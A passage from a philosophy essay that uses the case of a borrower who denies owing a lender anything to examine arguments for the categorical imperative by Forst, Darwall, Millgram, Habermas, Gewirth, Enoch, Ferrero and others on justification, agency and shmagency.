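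Newey also thinks Forst explains things in the wrong order. In Newey's view, a liar's inability to justify his lie to his victim is a sign that the lie is wrong, not what makes it wrong. Forst doesn't think either fact explains the other, since for him treating a person as an end just *is* treating them in ways one could justify to them as an equal. If Newey is right, a duty to give reasons could help people detect wrongs but could not be what makes them wrong, so it could not ground the categorical imperative.

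### What people can reject

Forst's standard also has to give answers in hard cases, such as when a killer attacks a woman who can save herself only by shooting him. He wants to live as much as she does. If wanting to live is a good enough reason to reject a norm, he can reject the norm that permits her to shoot and she can reject the norm that forbids it, so neither norm is justified. If it isn't a good enough reason, neither of them can reject the norm that favors the other, so both norms are valid even though they contradict each other.

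Reciprocity seems to solve this difficulty for Forst. The killer demands that the woman spare his life while he is trying to take hers. His objection doesn't count, because he is demanding something he denies her. She also doesn't have to explain herself before she fires. Forst distinguishes the justifications people actually exchange from those that would hold up in our best judgement, and hers only needs to be the second kind.

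But a pacifist might object on the killer's behalf. He believes that nobody may kill anyone, even in self-defence, and he would keep to this if someone attacked him. His norm is reciprocal, since he demands nothing that he denies to others. The norm that permits self-defence is also reciprocal, so reciprocity can't be used to choose between them. To do that, one has to ask how much being able to protect themselves matters to people, and whether it matters more than an attacker's life.

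Valentini (2016), in *On the Justification of Basic Rights*, argues that this problem is general. Forst wants the right to justification to come before any appeal to people's interests, but Valentini thinks this leaves it with too little content to support particular rights. We can't say whether free and equal people would reject a law confining them to their home towns unless we also suppose that they have an interest in moving about. Once we add such interests, Forst's theory begins to resemble the one he opposes, on which basic rights protect people's most important interests. Asking real people doesn't solve the problem, because their agreement would count only if they had reached it under fair conditions, and to describe those conditions we would need many of the rights we were trying to justify.

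Valentini also finds the theory roundabout. If someone asked why people have a right not to be tortured, Forst would have to answer that free and equal persons could not reject the principle against torture. Most people would expect him to mention that torture is cruel.

A defender of Forst could reply that moral claims are based on interests, but that interests become claims only when people raise them as equals. Valentini herself gives this some support. She grants that a stranger's urgent need may give me a duty to help him without giving him the standing to demand my help, so interests alone don't explain why people can hold one another to account. If the reply is right, moral claims depend on both people's interests and the duty to give reasons. The lender would then have to establish both that his losing money matters and that the borrower owes him an explanation.

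Even a complete defence of Forst's principle would not establish Kant's formula of universal law. No one has any reason to reject the train collector's habit of buying trains and never selling them, but his maxim fails Kant's test.

### Whether "I owe you nothing" is a demand

The American philosopher Stephen Darwall looks for mutual accountability in making demands, which is more basic than moral discussion. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he considers a man who is standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts, which would give him the same kind of reason to move that a bystander might have to push him off. If you instead demanded that he get off, you would be claiming the authority to demand this and treating him as answerable to you if he ignored the demand.

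Darwall argues that when you make a demand of this kind, unlike when you shove or threaten the man, you address him as someone who can see that the demand is legitimate and hold himself to it for that reason. So you credit him with the ability to hold people, including himself, to legitimate demands. In Darwall's view, you also presuppose that the two of you share a basic authority as free and rational persons, so he could make demands of you in return. Darwall hopes to get from this shared authority to a morality of mutual accountability much like Kant's.

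The doubtful step is from being able to recognize a legitimate demand to having the authority to make one. A driving instructor who tells a pupil to brake assumes that she can see why she should obey, but not that she may give him instructions. Darwall can answer that the instructor's special authority depends on a more basic authority that they share, which allows the pupil to object if he tells her to drive at a pedestrian. Most of us understand driving lessons that way, but a slaveholder might believe that his slaves can understand their duties and ought to perform them, yet have no right to demand anything of him. Darwall has to show that this view is incoherent as well as monstrous.

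When the borrower tells the lender "I owe you nothing", he may only be informing him that no debt exists, not making a demand. Informing him presupposes that the lender can understand what a debt is, but not that he has the authority to claim one. Newey makes a similar point about Forst. Someone who proves Pythagoras's theorem to a listener need not think the listener has a right to the proof, and a footballer may pass to a teammate she thinks should not be in the team.

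The borrower might instead mean "Stop asking me". If he thinks the lender *ought* to stop, he is claiming authority over the lender, and Darwall's argument applies. He also undercuts his own position, because if no one need justify their actions, the lender need not justify knocking on his door every morning. The borrower can want the lender to go away, and can say so without claiming authority over him, but he can't object that the lender has no good reason to be there.

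Newey notes that "Mind your own business" is often a good answer to someone who demands reasons. It works because people accept a boundary between what concerns others and what doesn't. A woman can say it to a neighbour who asks about her divorce. It would not help the borrower, because the money is the lender's business. By saying it, he would also concede that some questions deserve an answer, even if this one doesn't. He is safer if he keeps treating "I owe you nothing" as a plain statement.

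### Whether the categorical imperative passes its own test

Millgram argues that the categorical imperative defeats itself, which is what the lender has been trying to show about the denial. He targets the version of the formula of universal law found in Rawls, O'Neill, Korsgaard and Barbara Herman, which forbids acting on a maxim if universalizing it would frustrate either the maxim's own purpose or ends that any human agent must have.

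Someone who lives by this test also has a maxim, which is to act only on maxims that pass it, so as to make permissible decisions. Millgram applies the test to that maxim. In a world where everyone followed it, everyone would act on policies they regarded as exceptionless, and nobody would make an exception for anyone else. Millgram thinks no one could will such a world, because people constantly need exceptions.

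He gives several examples. In Milan, a guard refused to let him leave a rental car in a car park reserved for permit holders for the few minutes he needed to take his bags upstairs. A former colleague skipped so many classes at school that the rules required her expulsion. The school overlooked her absences, and she owes her university education and her career to that decision. An editor let a contributor miss a firm deadline after the contributor found a serious problem in his own paper. Otherwise, the volume would have lost the paper.

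Millgram argues that such cases are common because people choose their projects without knowing most of the rules they will run into, and other people make those rules without knowing about the projects, so the two will seldom happen to fit. This is why unions can threaten employers by working to rule. Kant's followers argue that we can't will a world without mutual help, since our projects would too often fail in it. Millgram says we can't will a world without exceptions for the same reason. It would follow that we have an imperfect duty to violate the categorical imperative now and then.

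Korsgaard has an answer, which Millgram quotes. We can treat our maxims as provisionally universal. When a maxim works badly in some case, we revise it rather than make an exception to it, and we then treat all similar cases in the same way.

Millgram objects that revising a rule has different effects from making an exception. If the car park let in everyone who needed five minutes, drivers would plan on it, and the next visitor would find the spaces full. If bright pupils could skip classes without penalty, they would stop attending and do worse. He also argues that people who kept revising their maxims would end up with something like the tax code, and could no longer tell what their maxims required or whether those maxims passed the test.

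Another Kantian answer is that only fairly general principles count as maxims, so the test doesn't apply to a guard's decision about one car. Millgram replies that nobody has found a clear line between maxims and more specific intentions. Without one, people could decide for themselves when the test applies, and a liar could say that his intention to tell this particular lie was too specific to count as a maxim.

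A Kantian does better to distinguish the rule of an institution from the maxim of the person who enforces it. "Permit holders only" is the car park's rule. The guard's maxim includes his purpose of keeping spaces free for people who have paid. If he lets a visitor unload while the car park is half empty, he breaks the rule but acts consistently with his maxim. Every guard could do the same, because they would refuse visitors whenever the spaces were filling up. Millgram objects to maxims with open-ended clauses such as "unless an exception is needed" because no one can work out what would happen if everyone adopted them. But the guard's purpose limits his exceptions well enough for us to predict the result.

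This doesn't cover the pupil who skipped her classes. The school could overlook her absences only because the other pupils didn't expect the same treatment. But the borrower's lie also works only as long as lenders don't expect it, and Kant designed his test to catch actions of this kind. A Kantian can therefore say that the school was unfair to the others, however well things turned out for her. Millgram's argument then depends on whether people could manage if the only exceptions were ones that everyone could know about. He thinks they could not, though he admits this is a judgement call.

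## The person who refuses to argue or does not care

So far the borrower has asserted that no one need justify their actions, answered the lender's objections and given up any position he saw he couldn't defend. Someone less cooperative could act on that claim without ever asserting it. He could also keep arguing, admit that he contradicts himself and say he doesn't mind. Or he could ask why he should argue at all, or even be an agent, if that commits him to morality. A reply that works against one of these refusals may not work against the others.

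### The borrower who says nothing

Suppose a lender asks for his money and the borrower shuts the door without answering. The borrower has asserted nothing, so the norm of assertion doesn't apply to him, and he isn't arguing, so the rules of argument don't apply either. The lender can't even tell what the borrower believes. Similarly, a man who never pays his taxes may think he owes none, or he may know that he owes them and hope nobody notices.

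Aristotle's comparison of a silent opponent to a plant doesn't fit the borrower, who could explain himself. An hour ago he bought groceries with the lender's money and argued with the grocer about the bill. He refuses to talk to one man about one subject, as a suspect may refuse to answer the police while chatting with his cellmate. And if the borrower really were like a plant, the lender would have no complaint against him, because we don't blame plants for what they do.

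Habermas took this opponent more seriously. In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, he imagines a sceptic who sees what arguing would commit him to and therefore refuses to argue. Habermas replies that the sceptic still lives among people who get things done by talking to one another. When he asks the way, makes appointments and complains to his landlord, he makes claims and accepts other people's. Even if he never argues, he can't avoid this everyday communication for long without losing his sanity or his life.

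This is plausible as a claim about human beings. But people can't go without sleep for long either, and it doesn't follow that they owe it to anyone to sleep. If the borrower must talk to people to stay sane, he has a reason to talk as long as he wants to stay sane, which is a hypothetical imperative. He can follow it by talking to the grocer, without opening the door to the lender.

Habermas could answer that he meant to point out that everyday talk already involves claims that other people may challenge, not to threaten the sceptic with illness. This is a better argument, but it does little to help the lender, because the borrower's dealings with the grocer show at most that he owes the grocer reasons. His one important claim to the lender was his promise to repay, which he has already taken back.

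Apel would add that the silent borrower is still thinking, which he counted as a kind of argument. Even so, the borrower can reason honestly and keep his answer to himself. Apel's argument may apply to the borrower's thinking, but it doesn't show that the lender has a right to hear his answer.

If people have a duty to justify their actions, the silent borrower is breaking it, and his silence doesn't excuse him. But the lender would have to establish that duty without a premise from the borrower.

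### The borrower who shrugs at contradiction

Suppose the borrower opens the door and listens, and that Gewirth was right that an agent who denies other people's rights contradicts himself. The borrower follows the proof, finds nothing wrong with it, and admits that he contradicts himself, but he still keeps the money.

Millard Schumaker (1979), in *The pain of self-contradiction*, raised this difficulty for Gewirth. As Beyleveld reports the objection, Gewirth's proof gives an agent a categorical reason to comply only if the "pain of contradiction" is certain to deter her. Philosophers often say that a person must accept a conclusion "on pain of contradiction", but people who contradict themselves seldom feel any pain. Someone can dismiss astrology as nonsense and still distrust Scorpios without being troubled by the inconsistency.

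Robert Nozick observed that a person who doesn't mind being called "irrational" can happily keep his belief. In a passage from *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that Beyleveld quotes, Nozick makes fun of the wish for a more effective penalty by imagining "arguments so powerful they set up reverberations in the brain", which kill anyone who refuses to accept the conclusion.

Whether it matters that someone refuses to argue or does not care depends on what the argument was meant to do. An auditor who finds that a company's books don't balance has proved it even if the owner dismisses her findings. She has failed only if her job was to make him return the money. Beyleveld takes Gewirth to be in the auditor's position, and distinguishes making a view rationally indefensible from making it impossible to hold. He also holds that "ought" applies only to people who can fail to do what they ought,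 so an argument that left its hearers unable to disobey would not give them a duty.

So the shrug doesn't refute anything, and the lender can go to court to get his money back. A more serious limitation is that a contradiction shows only that a person has to give something up, not what she has to give up. David Enoch makes this point in *Shmagency Revisited*, his chapter in Brady's *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). He considers someone who claims not to care about an aim that she does care about because she is an agent. She is inconsistent, but perhaps she should stop caring about the aim instead of withdrawing her claim.

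In the same way, if the borrower's treatment of the lender conflicts with a right he claims for himself, he can remove the conflict by repaying the money or by dropping the claim. Gewirth argued that no agent can drop it. If Gewirth was right, the borrower can become consistent only by repaying. This is why these arguments depend so heavily on finding something a person can't give up.

The borrower can't ignore every contradiction, though. He could not have planned his fraud while believing both that the lender would trust him and that the lender wouldn't. He has a practical reason to keep most of his beliefs consistent, because confusion about them would cost him money. But he loses nothing by ignoring this particular contradiction. The lender can fairly call him irrational for this, but can't show that he is imprudent.

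### The question "Why be an agent?"

Enoch imagines someone who, unlike the borrower who shrugs, doesn't admit that he is at fault. He is arguing against constitutivism, which derives norms for agents from what it is to be an agent. He first did so in 2006 and again in *Shmagency Revisited*, using a comparison with games.

If a chess player moves her king into check, one need only tell her that the rules forbid it. But a man who is arranging the pieces because he likes the look of them can answer "So what?" when told that he can't put the king there and still be playing chess. Even for a player, the rules settle only which moves are correct. She has a reason to make those moves only if she has a reason to play. In an example from *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015), the building is about to collapse, so the player should get out even if advancing the rook is the correct move.

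Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Suppose the lender tells the borrower that nobody counts as an agent without accepting the categorical imperative. The borrower can reply, in words Enoch wrote for such a sceptic, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like" (quoted in Ferrero 2009, *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*). He is happy to be a *shmagent*, someone who resembles an agent as closely as possible but lacks the feature that commits agents to morality. To answer him, the lender would have to give him a reason to be an agent. But if that reason doesn't come from the nature of agency, constitutivism hasn't explained where all our reasons come from.

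Enoch denies that it helps to add that nobody can stop being an agent. He gives the example of a chess variant that a player wins only if she gives checkmate in an even number of moves. Anyone in the early stages of an ordinary game is also playing this variant, but that gives her no reason to try to win it. He also considers his own patriotism unjustified and has tried to get rid of it. He still cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup, but even if he can't help caring, it doesn't follow that he should.

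### Whether anyone can ask it from outside

Ferrero argues that chess is a poor model for agency. Agency includes every other activity, since playing chess, abandoning the game and arranging the pieces are all things an agent does. A player can leave the board to consider whether to go on playing, but a person who considers whether to be an agent is already exercising agency.

Ferrero allows that agency can stop. People fall asleep, and some kill themselves, but a person who decides to do either still acts as an agent in carrying out the decision. A being wholly indifferent to agency could not object at all. If it uttered the sceptic's words, it would be like a parrot repeating sounds it had learned.

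Enoch suggested that people who cannot escape agency might take part in it half-heartedly, as someone forced to play chess at gunpoint might only go through the motions. Ferrero replies that the player does this for a purpose of his own, such as staying alive, and that acting for this purpose is already agency. So although a person can pretend to play chess without playing it, pretending to take part in agency requires being an agent.

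Enoch answers that constitutivists who argue this way have defeated an opponent without solving the problem. He imagines a philosopher who argues in a paper that writing papers is ruining philosophy. Her colleagues may find this funny, but if her arguments are good, they ought to stop writing papers. Likewise, constitutivists must still explain why the norms of agency matter, even if nobody can consistently stand outside agency and ask them to. Ferrero accepts part of this, since he says his reply disarms this sceptic without refuting him.

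Enoch is right that leaving the sceptic no position from which to object proves nothing about the norms of agency. But Ferrero has weakened the objection by challenging the comparison between agency and chess, which was the main ground for thinking that agents need a reason to be agents. If the comparison fails, constitutivists can ask why anyone should need such a reason.

Silverstein takes up that question, although he thinks Ferrero is wrong to call agency inescapable. Anything he does to leave his office is something he does while in it, yet he can easily leave. People leave agency just as easily every night. He focuses on who could be asking for a reason to be an agent. An agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being one, as when he considers whether to take a nap, drink a third martini, or throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. The agent answers by considering his reasons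 as an agent, and sometimes he should conclude that it is time to stop. That conclusion doesn't undermine those reasons, just as a captain's order to abandon ship doesn't show that he had no right to give orders.

Silverstein thinks the question makes no sense when a non-agent asks it, because only a being that can act for reasons has reasons to act. For example, people don't wake up for a reason, though they have reasons for setting an alarm.

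He concludes that constitutivists don't need to show that there is a reason to be an agent. An agent's reasons apply to her because she is an agent, whether or not it is good to be one. This seems correct as far as it goes. An explanation of why something is a reason need not begin with another reason, just as an explanation of why water is wet need not mention another wet thing.

But constitutivists still have to explain how being an agent gives someone reasons when playing chess does not. Silverstein answers that a reason may just be whatever is related in the right way to what makes something an action. Enoch allows that such an explanation might be available. The borrower, however, has never accepted a theory of what reasons are, so the lender would have to defend this one separately.

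Beyleveld's reply doesn't depend on such a theory. He defines agents as beings who are able and willing to pursue purposes voluntarily. The borrower wanted money and lied to get it, so he is an agent. Calling himself a shmagent doesn't change that, just as a man driving a car is a driver even if he denies it. He can't sensibly ask why he should be an agent rather than a shmagent, because a shmagent who pursues purposes *is* an agent.

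This argument stops the borrower from escaping by denying that he is an agent. It succeeds because Beyleveld requires so little of an agent, but for the same reason it doesn't show that agents have moral commitments. That still depends on Gewirth's argument, and if Gewirth's argument fails, the borrower can admit to being an agent without accepting any moral commitments.

### Intelligent beings that are not agents

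Later critics have tried to improve on Enoch's objection. Evan Tiffany, whose argument Leffler (2019) discusses in *New Shmagency Worries*, grants Ferrero that nobody can ask the question from outside agency, but objects that "agency" has changed its meaning. The agency that people can't escape is minimal, perhaps no more than the ability to act for reasons. Korsgaard needs a much richer kind, which includes a commitment to the categorical imperative, and it doesn't follow that everyone who has the minimal kind has the richer one.

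Leffler thinks this begs the question against Korsgaard, because she denies that human beings could have any thinner kind of agency. He therefore grants her theory and imagines creatures that don't fit it. His Martians do whatever their beliefs and desires lead them to do. His Saturnians have mental states that both represent the world and motivate them to act on it. Neither species acts on maxims that it tests as universal laws, so by Korsgaard's standard none of them are agents. Yet they are intelligent and well informed, weigh facts for and against what they might do, and could probably explain themselves if asked.

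These creatures seem to have reasons. If they do, Korsgaard's theory explains at best the reasons of only some beings. They also raise a difficulty for Silverstein, who compares shmagents to squirrels, which do all sorts of things but nothing for a reason. It would be odd to ask what a squirrel's reasons are, but not to imagine a Martian wondering whether it would be better off as an agent of Korsgaard's kind.

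A constitutivist could reply that Martians have reasons of a different sort, much as Korsgaard treats other animals as acting on instinct instead of on universal principles. Leffler answers that we can make the Martians more like us until we have no ground for denying that they have reasons in the ordinary sense. Korsgaard might then say that a creature that sophisticated must be acting on maxims. This is hard to settle in the abstract, but the lender can point to the borrower, who wanted money, believed that a lie would get it, and lied. Either that is enough for agency, in which case agency doesn't require a commitment to the categorical imperative, or the borrower isn't an agent, even though he reasons as well as the lender does.

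Some philosophers avoid this problem by claiming only that people *ought* to be agents of a demanding kind, which can be true even of someone who falls short of full agency. Leffler mentions Michael Bratman, who defends the norms of planning by their value for governing one's own life. Leffler objects that such theories fail to determine which reasons people have. They also depend on the value of being an agent, which is close to the independent reason that Enoch asked for, and the borrower can question that value too.

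### How hard each starting point is to escape

The arguments against the borrower have started from asserting, arguing and acting. He can give up some of these activities more easily than others, and each commits him to different things. The table lists only the commitments that are hard to dispute.

| Starting point | How a person can stop | What it plausibly commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Asserting | Say nothing, or take the claim back | Having grounds for the claim, or withdrawing it when they can't defend it |
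| Arguing | Change the subject or walk away | Judging objections on their merits, whoever raises them |
| Acting | Fall asleep, lose consciousness or die | Taking the necessary means to their ends, or giving up the ends |

A categorical duty must still bind the borrower after he walks away from the argument, so in this respect acting is a better starting point than arguing. He can stop acting by going to sleep, but that doesn't free him to cheat anyone, because he has to be awake to cheat. A lifeguard who dozes off on duty is not an agent while she sleeps, but she was one when she lay down, so her duty applied to that choice.

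Acting, by itself, commits a person to very little, and Enoch thinks this is a problem for all constitutivists. If they include more in agency, they can derive more norms, but it becomes less plausible that every agent meets the description. Chess is again an example. Playing chess plausibly requires following most of the rules. It is much less plausible that it requires wanting to win, because a father who lets his daughter beat him is still playing.

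Apel's argument changes in the same way when he extends it from discussion to thought. The starting point becomes harder to escape, because it is easy to leave a discussion but very hard to stop thinking, but the commitment becomes weaker. In a discussion, the borrower has to let the lender speak and take the lender's objections seriously. When he thinks alone, he has to consider only the objections that occur to him, and he can do this fairly while planning another fraud.

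Korsgaard believes that acting involves valuing humanity in everyone. If she were right, no one could avoid a moral commitment, because no one can avoid acting. But an egoist can act without valuing other people's humanity. If she defined acting more narrowly to exclude him, he could keep doing what he does now and say that it isn't acting in her sense.

This pattern does not always hold. Asserting is easy to give up yet commits people to very little, and nobody has proved that an activity can't be both unavoidable and morally demanding. Resentment is not an example of such an activity, although most people find it very hard not to resent being cheated and, as Korsgaard's example of the tormentor suggests, to resent someone is to think that he had an obligation. Resentment is hard to give up only in the way that Enoch finds patriotism hard to give up. A person can feel it and still think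 it unjustified, and a Martian might never feel it at all.
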